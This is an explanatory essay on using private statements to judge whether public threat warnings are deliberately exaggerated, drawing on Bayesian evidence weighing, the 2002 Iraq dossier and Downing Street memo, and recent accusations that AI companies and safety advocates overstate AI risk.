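# Private and Public Statements as Evidence of Deliberate Threat Exaggeration

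## Deliberate exaggeration and why private statements are used to test for it

Deliberate exaggeration of a threat means stating a danger as greater, or more certain, than the speaker believes it to be. Critics have long accused governments that wanted a war of doing this. Since at least 2023 they have also accused artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and the suspicion extends to researchers and nonprofits that warn about AI. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so one common test compares the public warning with the speaker's private statements, meaning minutes, emails, diaries, internal chats and other words for a limited audience. If an official tells the public that disaster is near and tells colleagues that it isn't, the private version is a reason to doubt the public one. The Downing Street memo, a leaked record of a 2002 meeting on Iraq between British ministers and officials,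 is probably the most famous document used this way.

Threat inflation is a broader term than deliberate exaggeration. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines it in a chapter on American defense politics as "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger", and adds that it need not involve lying. A speaker can describe a worst case and leave out how improbable it is. In the chapter's example, someone warns a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling her about heliskiers buried by snow in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may be true, but the warning omits that an avalanche on her own slope is very unlikely, so she comes away more frightened than she should be.

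Thrall and Cramer, two political scientists who edited a volume of essays on the subject, put more emphasis on purpose, defining it as an effort by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Both definitions compare speech with the real size of the danger, so anyone who applies them needs a rough idea of that size. Inspectors could eventually check Iraq for weapons, but there is no agreed measurement of the risk of human extinction through AI, so a critic who calls those warnings inflated must first show that the risk is smaller than they claim. Deliberate exaggeration is a different kind of claim because it compares speech with the speaker's own belief. Documents can provide evidence of that belief even while the danger remains in dispute.

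### Lying, spin and concealment

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. *Why Leaders Lie*, Mearsheimer's study of deception in international politics, divides deception into lying, spinning and concealment. A person lies when he makes a statement that he knows or suspects to be false, hoping that others will think it true. He spins when he emphasizes the facts that suit him and plays down the rest. VPM's *Excerpt* (2011) from the book describes spinning as "exaggeration or distortion, not prevarication". Trial lawyers spin as part of their job, though their professional rules forbid them to knowingly make false statements.

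Concealment means withholding information that would weaken one's case. Mearsheimer gives an example from before the Iraq war. Two captured al-Qaeda figures separately told American interrogators that Osama bin Laden had considered an alliance with Saddam Hussein and decided against it. The Bush administration, which was arguing that bin Laden and Hussein were collaborating, did not tell the public what the prisoners had said.

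These boundaries are not always clear, because Mearsheimer also counts it as lying when someone arranges true facts to imply something he knows is untrue. The Cato Institute's chapter says the person with the avalanche tales was not lying, but under Mearsheimer's rule that depends on his intent. The same true stories would be a lie if he knew the slope was safe and wanted the skier to think otherwise, but not if he just got carried away.

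Speakers can also overstate their certainty. One of the four major lies that Mearsheimer attributes to the Bush administration is its claim to know with complete certainty that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. On his account, officials misrepresented their own knowledge, so the claim would have been false even if the weapons had turned up. This matters for AI because many warnings about it are given as probabilities. If a researcher publicly says that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone but privately puts the figure at 1 percent, she is exaggerating tenfold. Waiting to see what happens would not expose her, because humanity's survival would be compatible with both numbers.

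A search for outright lies can also miss the main methods of exaggeration. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, attributes the failure of the American debate over Iraq in 2002–03 to the administration's success in withholding or manipulating information that would have weakened the case for invasion. Much of that is concealment and spin. Deliberate exaggeration includes lies, concealment and spin, so long as the speaker knowingly leaves the audience more alarmed than he is.

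### Why the public text cannot settle the matter

Sincere misperception and deliberate exaggeration are rival explanations for a warning that overstates a danger. A speaker who sincerely misperceives the danger believes the warning, perhaps because of bad information or a psychological bias, while one who deliberately exaggerates knows that the warning overstates the danger.

Scholars disagree about whether leaders more often exaggerate threats deliberately or misperceive them. The Cato Institute's chapter argues that analysts diagnose misperception too often, partly because it flatters them to think they can correct leaders' errors and partly because dishonesty is hard to detect. In its own theory, the main cause of national errors about threats is leaders' tendency to mislead the public on purpose. But the chapter allows that new political leaders, who grow up amid constant alarm, learn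 to repeat it either because that seems politically safe or because they believe it. Both kinds of leader could give the same speech, and even a close reading would not show which of them believed it.

Knowing a speaker's interests is of limited help. An interest gives a person a reason to exaggerate, but it can also shape what the person honestly believes. According to the Cato Institute's chapter, prudent warnings are hard to distinguish from threat inflation when the speaker's job is to warn others, since conscientious and self-serving safety officers will both talk about danger often.

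Private statements offer a way in because the audience changes. Someone who inflates a danger to move the public has less reason to keep it up among colleagues who are in on the plan, so deliberate exaggeration predicts an overstatement gap: the speaker sounds more worried in public than in private. Here is an invented engineer who wants money for a dam:

Someone says at a press conference, "This dam could fail before spring, and everyone downstream is in danger." In an email that evening, the same person writes, "It's good for another twenty years, but that ought to get us the repair budget."

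The reverse pattern is an understatement gap, in which the speaker sounds less worried in public than in private. Give the engineer a different employer, one that would have to pay for an evacuation:

Someone says at a press conference, "The dam is sound and residents have no cause for concern." In an email that evening, the same person writes, "I wouldn't let my own kids sleep in that valley."

An engineer who believes a dam is failing, and has no reason to hide it, should sound about equally worried in private and in public. Sincere misperception predicts the same, since an engineer who is honestly mistaken also believes the dam is failing. Comparing private and public statements cannot identify a speaker who has talked himself into a convenient fear, because he believes what he says and will show no gap between the two.

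### The charge that AI warnings are marketing or lobbying

Some of the public statements about AI at issue warn of catastrophe within months. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) collected several from the AI safety community, a small circle of researchers and nonprofits concerned mainly with existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones called the shortest of these timescales an outlier even within that community, most of whose members expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

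One form of the accusation is about regulation. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He said they were attempting regulatory capture and that, if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

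David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, made the charge against one company. On October 14, 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay describing himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks repeated the claim in August 2026. The claim, as Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, is that the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily comply with, and that the rules then eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

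LeCun applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's published findings about a cyberattack, which the company said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. A US senator had responded to the findings by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports LeCun's reply that companies like Anthropic use questionable studies to stoke fear and shut out open-source competitors.

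The other form of the accusation is about sales. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access to a small group of organizations instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of the men LeCun had accused in 2023, called this "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared it to a company announcing that it has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offering you a shelter for $100 million, provided it picks you as a customer. Altman also granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

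NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online education company Coursera, listed three things that companies gain from talk of the end of the world: publicity, investors who conclude that the technology must be very powerful, and regulation that crushes free models. Safety advocates outside the companies have no model to sell, so they are suspected of other motives. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists, among the possible explanations for the latest warnings, that the people giving them are exaggerating "in service of relevance or funding".

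Few of these accusers say outright that the warnings are insincere. In the August exchange, Sacks wrote that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", which credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with a real conviction. In Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, LeCun called the alarm over Mythos "BS from self-delusion", which is a charge of misperception. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings a sales pitch but doesn't doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers he discusses. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, treats the warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so the argument could still hold even if Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, was right to deny that such fears were a marketing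 stunt.

Private emails cannot refute the claim that the warnings help to sell AI, because that claim is about the warnings' effects. Only the stronger claim, that the people issuing the warnings don't believe them, predicts an overstatement gap. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports a widespread suspicion that the forecasts are cynical, and adds that most people can only wonder because they cannot see inside the companies.

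The accused have mostly answered the charge about regulation. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that damaging startups, which are among its most important customers, "makes no sense for us". This is a fair answer to Sacks on startups, but a weaker one to LeCun, since the exemption does not cover a company as large as Meta that wants to give its models away.

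The blogger Scott Alexander offers a broader defense in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is good evidence against the idea that the industry invented the fear to sell products. It is weaker evidence about any particular warning today, because someone who was sincerely afraid in 2015 can still exaggerate the danger of his own or a rival's model a decade later. The early statements were also public, so they don't provide private statements to compare with the public ones.

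None of this can show whether AI is dangerous. People are often sincerely wrong, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it doesn't believe it. Mearsheimer notes that someone who thinks he is lying may have his facts wrong and tell the truth by accident. If the dam in the invented example had burst in February, the engineer's public warning would have been correct, but he would still have been lying when he gave it.

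## What a private statement can prove about sincerity

A private statement is evidence about a speaker's sincerity only if sincere and insincere speakers differ in how likely they are to make it. If a liar would have been just as likely as a believer to write the same email, the email doesn't help tell them apart. The likelihood ratio measures this difference as how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

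Political scientists rely on the same idea in process tracing, which means explaining a single case by testing rival explanations against detailed evidence from inside it. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the rule for updating a belief (Bayes' rule) in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

They advise estimating the ratio by assuming each hypothesis in turn and asking how surprising the evidence would then be.

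### How far one private note can move a belief

Suppose the director of a small nonprofit warns in public that AI could kill millions of people, and a journalist is 80 percent confident (odds of 4 to 1) that she believes it. The journalist then obtains a private note in which the director repeats the warning to a close friend who has no stake in the matter. The probability that she would write such a note might be 0.7 if she is sincere but 0.2 if she is insincere, since she would then have little reason to keep up the act with a friend. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.2, or 3.5, which raises the odds to 14 to 1. The journalist should now be about 93 percent confident.

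The probabilities in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured how often sincere and insincere people write such notes. The table repeats the calculation for two other notes, starting from 80 percent each time.

| Private note | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Belief in her sincerity afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the warning to a confidant | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 93% |
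| Repeats the warning to a donor who shares the fear | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 85% |
| Expresses doubt about the warning | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 33% |

Even if the notes to the confidant and the donor were identical, the one to the donor would be weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere director would also want the donor to think she was afraid. The note of doubt has the largest effect, since sincere people seldom disown their warnings. It still leaves a one in three chance that she is sincere, because she might have been joking or trying to calm a friend who was losing sleep.

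Fairfield and Charman would describe the evidence here as "the director told this person X", and not simply as X. In their own example, an adviser to a president tells a researcher that Congress agreed to negotiate over pensions after the president appealed to the public. The adviser would have little reason to distort the story if it were true, but he would also have good reason to tell it if the president's chief of staff had actually bribed the legislators. So a researcher can't rate the adviser's general reliability and apply that rating to whatever he says. Likewise, the director's reputation for honesty matters less than what she would tell this particular reader if she were exaggerating.

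More notes of the same kind may add very little. A director who has decided to keep up appearances with a donor will probably do it every time she writes, so if the journalist found ten fearful notes to the donor, the nine after the first would be close to what either hypothesis predicts. Multiplying the ratio of 1.4 by itself ten times would push belief in the director's sincerity past 99 percent, but only by treating the notes as independent. Fairfield and Charman require each new piece of evidence to be judged in light of the pieces already counted, and they admit that this can be extremely hard to do with qualitative material.

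A director can also be insincere in different ways. She might be afraid but round her estimate up, or she might think the danger is remote and talk about it only to raise money. Her private notes would differ in the two cases. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a murder suspect's glove found at the crime scene. The glove is weak evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but much stronger if the only other suspect is a total stranger. A critic who says the director doesn't believe her own claims should therefore specify what she does believe, because otherwise readers can't judge how well the documents fit the accusation.

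The result depends partly on the starting figure of 80 percent. Someone who began at 20 percent would reach only 47 percent after the note to the confidant. One remedy Fairfield and Charman propose is to publish the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting point. People who disagree about the director can then still agree on which way the note should move them, and roughly how far.

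They also concede that the numbers in such work are partly arbitrary. The case for writing them down anyway is that people make these judgments with or without numbers. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) reports a similar point from his fellow political scientist Macartan Humphreys, that Bayesian analysis makes such judgments more transparent and reliable. In the director's case, two people arguing about the donor note can find that they disagree only about the probability that a fraud would have written it.

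### What happens when an opponent picks the document

So far, the journalist has come across notes that no one selected for their content. Now suppose an opponent of the director obtains 200 of her emails and reads them all to find one line expressing doubt. Suppose also that a sincere person writes such a line in 1 percent of emails, because people have moods and try out arguments, while an insincere person does so in 5 percent.

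If the journalist had drawn one email at random and found doubt in it, the likelihood ratio would be one fifth, and belief in the director's sincerity would fall from 80 percent to 44 percent. But the opponent looked through all 200 emails. The chance that at least one contains a doubting line is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent, if the director is sincere, and 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or nearly 100 percent, if the director is insincere. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.87, and the journalist's belief falls only from 80 percent to about 78 percent, because the opponent was very likely to find a doubting line in either case.

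This selection effect depends heavily on how many emails the opponent searched. If the opponent had searched only 20, the chances would have been 18 percent and 64 percent, and the same quotation would have lowered belief to 53 percent. A newspaper reader who doesn't know how many emails were searched can't tell which of these figures applies.

An unsuccessful search would have been much more informative. Under these assumptions, finding no line expressing doubt in 200 emails is about 3,800 times more probable if the director is sincere than if the director is insincere. But an opponent who found nothing would have no reason to announce it, so the public is likely to hear only about searches that found something damaging.

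The number of doubting lines is a better guide to sincerity than the existence of one. A sincere director would write about two in 200 emails and an insincere one about ten. If the whole archive contains two, the evidence favors sincerity by about 140 to 1, and if it contains ten, it favors insincerity by nearly 3,900 to 1. Five would give the journalist almost no evidence either way. These figures are too extreme because they assume that each email is independent of the others, which isn't true of real correspondence. An opponent with only two such lines could print both and make the director look like a fraud, even though a sincere director would be expected to write two.

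The person choosing the documents can mislead readers without lying. Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" who wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. By law he can make only true statements, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. A buyer who can't look at the box and add up all the signs herself has to think about what he left out. Defenders can select evidence in the same way as opponents, for example by releasing only the director's most frightened email.

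However, selection can sometimes make evidence more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest values picked from a larger sample with the same amount of random data, and shows that either can be more informative, depending on how the data are distributed. Similarly, if a determined opponent has read every email and the worst line he can produce is mild, that is reassuring about the emails he didn't quote. But the journalist can draw this conclusion only if she knows how he searched.

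Even then, readers may not make the right allowance. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment, based on an earlier model by the same three economists, in which a "researcher" could manipulate the choice of a sample to win an "evaluator's" approval. The researchers behaved much as the model predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the selection.

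### Smoking guns and hoops

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) adapts a scheme from earlier writers that classifies evidence by its strength. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis, but failing it only weakens the hypothesis somewhat. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't confirm it.

An email in which the director writes, "I don't believe any of this, but it keeps the money coming in," would be very strong evidence for the charge against her, because she would be very unlikely to write that if she were sincere. The absence of such an email would prove little, because most people who were exaggerating for money would avoid admitting it in writing.

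Suppose a critic claims that the director read a reassuring study in March and suppressed it when she gave a frightening speech in April. The date the study reached her inbox provides a hoop test, because the claim can be true only if she had the study by April. An arrival date in May would disprove the claim, while one in March would leave it possible but unproven, since she may have read the study and thought it was wrong.

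A lack of private doubt is some evidence that a speaker was sincere, but it doesn't prove it, because a careful person who exaggerates may never admit it in writing. People who defend a speaker sometimes treat this lack of doubt as a failed hoop test, which would rule out deliberate exaggeration. They would be right if everyone who exaggerates eventually admitted it in private. The evidence is stronger when the speaker wrote freely about other awkward subjects. If she was rude about her donors and frank about her budget but never expressed doubt about AI, the absence of doubt counts for more than it would in an archive of cautious office prose.

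Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, and Fairfield and Charman would drop them because evidence varies in degree, not in kind. They prefer to measure the weight of evidence in decibels, where every additional 10 decibels multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten. Evidence that strongly favors one explanation over another should reach roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. They point out that one published example of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 20 percent and 5 percent under the two explanations, reaches only 6 decibels.

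On this scale, the director's note of doubt carries about 9 decibels against her, and the note to the confidant about 5 in her favor. The line her opponent picked out of 200 emails carries less than 1, and the statistician I. J. Good thought 1 decibel was about the smallest difference anyone could reliably judge. None of these comes close to proving anything by itself. Several notes to different people who had no stake in the matter could add up to a strong case, if they weren't all versions of the same message.

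### Five conditions for a sound comparison

The example suggests five conditions for comparing private and public statements. The two statements should come from the same speaker, concern the same claim and date from the same period. The speaker should have had little reason to impress the private audience, and the reader should know how the documents were selected.

Accusations that an organization deliberately exaggerated a threat often fail because the private doubt and the public warning came from different people. If a director warns of disaster and her head of research calls the warning overblown in a private email, the two of them disagree. The email is evidence of what the director believed only if there is reason to think that she read it and was persuaded. Otherwise it shows at most that she heard an objection and went ahead. That may be reckless, or a failure to tell the public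 about a disagreement, but it isn't the same as saying something she thought was false.

Differences in what the two statements claim are easier to miss. The director may say in public that AI could kill millions of people and write in private that it probably won't. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can honestly say both. She may also dismiss a current chatbot as useless while fearing what its successors could do in ten years, or expect a disaster only if governments fail to act. The statements contradict each other only if they are about the same systems and the same period, and rest on the same assumptions. They are easier to compare if she gave numbers, because words like "could" and "serious risk" cover a wide range.

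The date of a private statement matters because people change their minds. If a director wrote in a 2021 email that talk of catastrophe was silly, and began warning about it in 2024, she may have learned something in between. The email would be damaging only if she claimed to have held her present view all along. Likewise, an early email expressing fear cannot show that she is still afraid.

The audience condition most obviously rules out statements to donors. Sam Altman's 2015 emails to Elon Musk about the danger of AI, for example, are weaker evidence of his sincerity because they went to a donor. Job candidates, allies and anxious employees may also expect to hear a certain level of alarm. Conversely, a director writing to a friend who finds the subject ridiculous may play down her fear to avoid looking like a crank. Suppose this raised the probability that a sincere director would write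 a doubting note from 0.05 to 0.25, and left the probability for an insincere one at 0.4. The note would then reduce belief in her sincerity only to 71 percent, compared with 33 percent in the original example. An email also isn't really private if its writer expects lawyers or reporters to read it one day.

Knowing how the documents were selected is often the hardest condition to meet. After a leak or hack, such as the theft of climate scientists' emails, a reader may see damaging sentences without knowing how many other messages the thief or the critics passed over. Ideally she would have the whole archive or a random sample of it. Failing that, she should at least know how many documents someone searched, what they were looking for and whether they had an interest in the result. She should also ask what never entered the archive, since people may save their frankest remarks for phone calls.

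### Fears that leave no gap

Even a comparison that meets all five conditions cannot detect self-persuasion. Suppose the journalist's 80 percent belief in the director's sincerity combines a 50 percent chance that the director came to her fear by weighing the evidence and a 30 percent chance that the director talked herself into it because it suited her nonprofit. The remaining 20 percent is for deliberate exaggeration. The director would be equally likely to write a fearful note to her friend in either sincere case, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

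The note to the confidant lowers the chance of deliberate exaggeration from 20 percent to 7 percent. It raises the chance that she formed her view from the evidence to 58 percent, but it also raises the chance that she talked herself into it, from 30 percent to 35 percent.

Other evidence might separate the two, such as whether her fear came before the job that depends on it, or whether she has ever accepted a finding that hurt her fundraising. A diary kept during the years when her view changed could be especially useful if it recorded her reasons.

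### Judging why other people are afraid

Documents are often scarce, so critics guess what the speaker is thinking. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested a related skill in a survey experiment with 839 Americans. Each participant first rated the danger of either climate change or illegal immigration on a scale from 0 to 100.

About half of them then described their own concerns by rating the importance of nine possible harms, including bodily injury, financial loss and loss of status for their group. The others guessed how people worried about the issue would answer the same questions. Landau-Wells used the answers of those in the first group who had rated the danger at 50 or more to map the range of concerns that worried people plausibly have. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside that range, which is a generous standard because the guess didn't have to match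 any real person's answers. To estimate how often guesses would count as accurate by chance, she ran 500 simulations with random answers.

Among the guessers who themselves thought the issue was at least moderately dangerous, 80 percent were accurate on immigration and 86 percent on climate change. Among those who didn't, the figures were 60 and 59 percent, which is no better than chance. Of the 500 random simulations, 237 were more accurate than this second group on immigration and 105 were on climate change.

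When these participants guessed wrong, their answers were still closer than random ones would have been. Landau-Wells concludes that they made an effort but had the wrong picture of the people they were thinking about. After she controlled for party and ideology, participants who shared the belief that the issue was dangerous still had two to three times the odds of guessing accurately. Asking participants to first think about the worried group's emotions made no significant difference.

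The experiment studied why people feel threatened and didn't ask anyone to judge whether someone was faking, so it doesn't show how often critics are wrong when they call a warning insincere. But it does give some reason to distrust one common way of reaching that conclusion. A critic who thinks the danger from AI is small may not understand why an intelligent person would be so afraid of it, and may conclude that the person must want money or attention. Landau-Wells's results suggest that people in the critic's position are bad at imagining such fears even when they try. If so, a sincere speaker would probably baffle the critic as much as an insincere one would, so the critic's bafflement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of insincerity.

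People who share the fear are not necessarily better judges of sincerity. In the experiment, they were good at guessing what worried people like themselves were worried about, but only random assignment had separated the two groups. Nobody was pretending to be worried, so the experiment didn't test whether they could detect pretense. Someone who already fears AI could easily attribute good reasons to a speaker who has none.

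## The Downing Street memo and the drafts of the British dossier on Iraq

On July 23, 2002, eight months before the invasion of Iraq, British Prime Minister Tony Blair met senior ministers, intelligence chiefs and his top military commander at 10 Downing Street. Matthew Rycroft, a foreign policy aide, wrote the memo recording the meeting. He called it "extremely sensitive" and told the recipients to make no further copies. The Sunday Times published it on May 1, 2005, but most of the media ignored the story for weeks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Media and the Downing Street Memos* (2005).

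Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just been to Washington. According to Rycroft's minute, Dearlove told the meeting that President Bush wanted to remove Saddam Hussein by military action and to justify this by "the conjunction of terrorism and WMD", meaning weapons of mass destruction. The memo became famous for the next sentence, "But the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Cole (2005) posted the passage on his blog with the words "Here is the smoking gun". The passage records a senior official complaining in private about how Washington was using intelligence. It doesn't show that anyone disbelieved the warnings about Iraq's weapons, and the rest of the minute suggests that the people in the room believed them.

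### What the people in the room believed

PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005) reproduces the full minute, which has one other passage that supports the charge of exaggeration. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, said the case for war was thin because Saddam was not threatening his neighbors and had less WMD capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. Two months later, Straw's government told the public that Iraq was a serious and current threat. But Straw's claim that Iraq's capability was small assumes that it had one.

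Others made the same assumption. Blair said that "it was the regime that was producing the WMD". The chief of the defence staff, listing what his planners still didn't know, asked what would happen "if Saddam used WMD on day one". David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, said Saddam could also use the weapons on Kuwait, and Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, added Israel.

These men were planning a war in secret, so they had no public to impress. If they had regarded the weapons as a pretext, it would have been odd to discuss where Saddam might fire them. But a careful commander would discuss that even if he thought it only fairly likely that Iraq had usable weapons. The exchange is therefore good evidence that they had not cynically invented the threat, but much weaker evidence that any of them was certain Iraq had such weapons. John Scarlett, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee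 (JIC), which gives the government its agreed intelligence assessments, opened the meeting with a summary of the latest intelligence. Rycroft's record of that summary covers the regime's toughness and the army's morale but does not mention weapons.

Fred Kaplan, in Slate's *Let's Go to the Memo*, read the minute together with six other leaked British documents and concluded that leaders in both governments believed their claims. He argued that "fixed around" a policy meant that intelligence was sifted and interpreted to strengthen a case, whereas "fixed" alone would mean it was falsified. In one of the other documents, a March 2002 letter to Straw, the Foreign Office official Peter Ricketts called Iraq's weapons programs "extremely worrying" but said that, as far as anyone knew, Iraq had not stepped them up. He wrote that Britain's tolerance of them had changed since September 11.

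In Kaplan's view, the officials embellished the evidence for something they were sure was true. He compared them to the prosecutors in a joke by the columnist Murray Kempton, who came out of a mobster's trial saying, "They're framing a guilty man in there." Kaplan still called Bush deceptive. His reading is persuasive for the British, but all seven documents are British, so they record only British impressions of what Bush's officials believed.

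### How the "fixed" sentence reached the page

The famous sentence is Rycroft's summary of Dearlove's impression of the Americans. It fails the first of the five conditions as a test of the Americans' sincerity, because the speaker is not an American.

It isn't clear which Americans Dearlove meant. Michael Smith, the reporter who obtained the memo, notes on his page, *the downing street memos*, that Dearlove had just come from talks with George Tenet, the director of the CIA. James Risen's book *State of War*, in a passage reposted by Blogging Bernie Ward (2006), cites a former CIA official who said the two men went off alone for about an hour and a half on July 20. Risen could not establish what they discussed.

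Dearlove later told the official British investigation of the war that he had also had "quite contentious and difficult conversations" with Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, April to July 2002*. He said his remark about fixing referred to attempts "to join up terrorism and Iraq", with which he "radically disagreed". He had earlier told Tenet that the vice president's circle was "playing fast and loose with the evidence" about Iraq and al-Qaeda, according to a page of Tenet's memoir quoted by the blog This Modern World. If that is what he meant, the remark was a private accusation of exaggeration about an alleged alliance with terrorists, not about weapons. The National Security Archive (2010), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, suggests that the remark instead referred to a CIA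 white paper on Iraq's weapons that officials were redrafting that summer.

By the time Dearlove gave these explanations, he had an obvious reason to soften a line that had embarrassed both governments. The memoir claims that he had objected to the word "fixed" in the draft minute and "corrected it". This Modern World asked sarcastically why nobody had released the corrected version. The Iraq Inquiry's evidence largely answers that question. The Inquiry saw the document in which Dearlove asked for an amendment, so he didn't invent the complaint for the memoir. But Rycroft checked his notes, talked to others who had been there and left his record unchanged. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had also taken handwritten notes at the meeting, and when the Inquiry asked Dearlove about them, he accepted that he might well have said "fitted". Falsification is a less natural reading of that word,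 though it still implies that the policy came first.

Rycroft was also not certain whose view the minute's first conclusion recorded. The conclusion was that Britain should assume it would take part in any military action. In a private hearing, the Iraq Inquiry (2010) asked him whether this was the view of the whole meeting or only of Blair. He was "pretty sure" that it was Blair's summing up, but couldn't say so "hand on heart" because he hadn't written "The Prime Minister concluded".

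The minute is also not a random sample of what officials said in private, because most conversations left no formal record. *The Lightning Flash on the Road to Baghdad* (Hennessy, 2004) reports testimony by Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, that officials minuted three of about 17 meetings a day in Downing Street. Rycroft estimated that he wrote five to ten formal records a day and perhaps 50 to 100 emails. The Independent's *Details from Blair's Iraq calls were deleted* reports that he also told the Inquiry he wrote two accounts of a call between Blair and Bush on about five occasions, and left what Blair considered personal out of the version for other departments. So officials may leave things out of even a secret record, depending on who will read it.

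The leaker then chose what to release. Smith wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *The Real News in the Downing Street Memos* that he received the minute in the middle of the 2005 election campaign, when the war was hurting Blair. But the leaker gave him the whole minute, so readers could see the remarks about Kuwait and Israel as well as the damaging one about Washington.

### The drafts behind the dossier

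The British government published its dossier, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, on September 24, 2002. Official inquiries and freedom of information requests have since made public many of the drafts, emails and secret assessments behind it. These documents allow a much closer comparison than the memo does, because a reader can compare public and private sentences about the same claim, written within days of each other by the same small group of officials.

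In *Report X Marks the Spot* (2014), Herring and Robinson compared private and public statements in detail by following the dossier's text from draft to draft, along with the messages officials sent about it. Earlier writers, including Mearsheimer, had mostly inferred deceit from the gap between public certainty and private doubt. Herring and Robinson wanted to show how that gap arose. They asked first whether a claim misled readers about the intelligence, and then whether anyone intended it to. They allowed for honest error and self-deception, and acknowledged where the evidence was inconclusive.

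In early 2002, while officials were drafting a paper on four countries with weapons programs, one official noted that "Iraq continues to look a bit thin". Straw complained on March 11 that the paper did not quite show why Iraq was an exceptional threat. Four days later Scarlett suggested covering only Iraq, which he said would have the advantage of "obscuring the fact that in terms of WMD, Iraq is not that exceptional". The government dropped the other three countries from the paper.

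This is probably the most incriminating sentence in the collection. Scarlett, who would later take charge of the dossier, was recommending a change because it would hide something he believed to be true, that other countries were about as dangerous as Iraq. It is hard to imagine an honest reason for putting it that way. But he gave no sign of doubting that Iraq had weapons.

Blair's words are harder to interpret. On March 17 he wrote to Powell that "the immediate WMD problems don't seem obviously worse than 3 years ago". In September he told Parliament that Saddam's WMD program was "active, detailed and growing". New intelligence had arrived in the intervening six months, so he could have changed his mind. How much of a change that intelligence justified depends on how good it was.

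The most important item was a report that reached the JIC's chairman on September 11. Brian Jones, who ran the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with chemical and biological weapons, later called it Report X. It apparently claimed that Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents, but it contained little or no specific evidence and mostly said that evidence would follow. It came from what MI6 called a "new source on trial", who was passing on what someone else had told him. Dearlove briefed Blair on September 12 and, by his own account, told him that the source was unproven. The evidence never came, and MI6 disowned the source in July 2003.

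The table follows one claim, that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, through documents that Herring and Robinson cite.

| Date in 2002 | Document | How certain it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 9 | Secret JIC assessment | Intelligence "indicates" production |
| September 10–11 | Draft dossier | Iraq has stocks, some "probably from more recent production" |
| September 16 | Draft dossier | Intelligence "allows us to judge" that production has continued |
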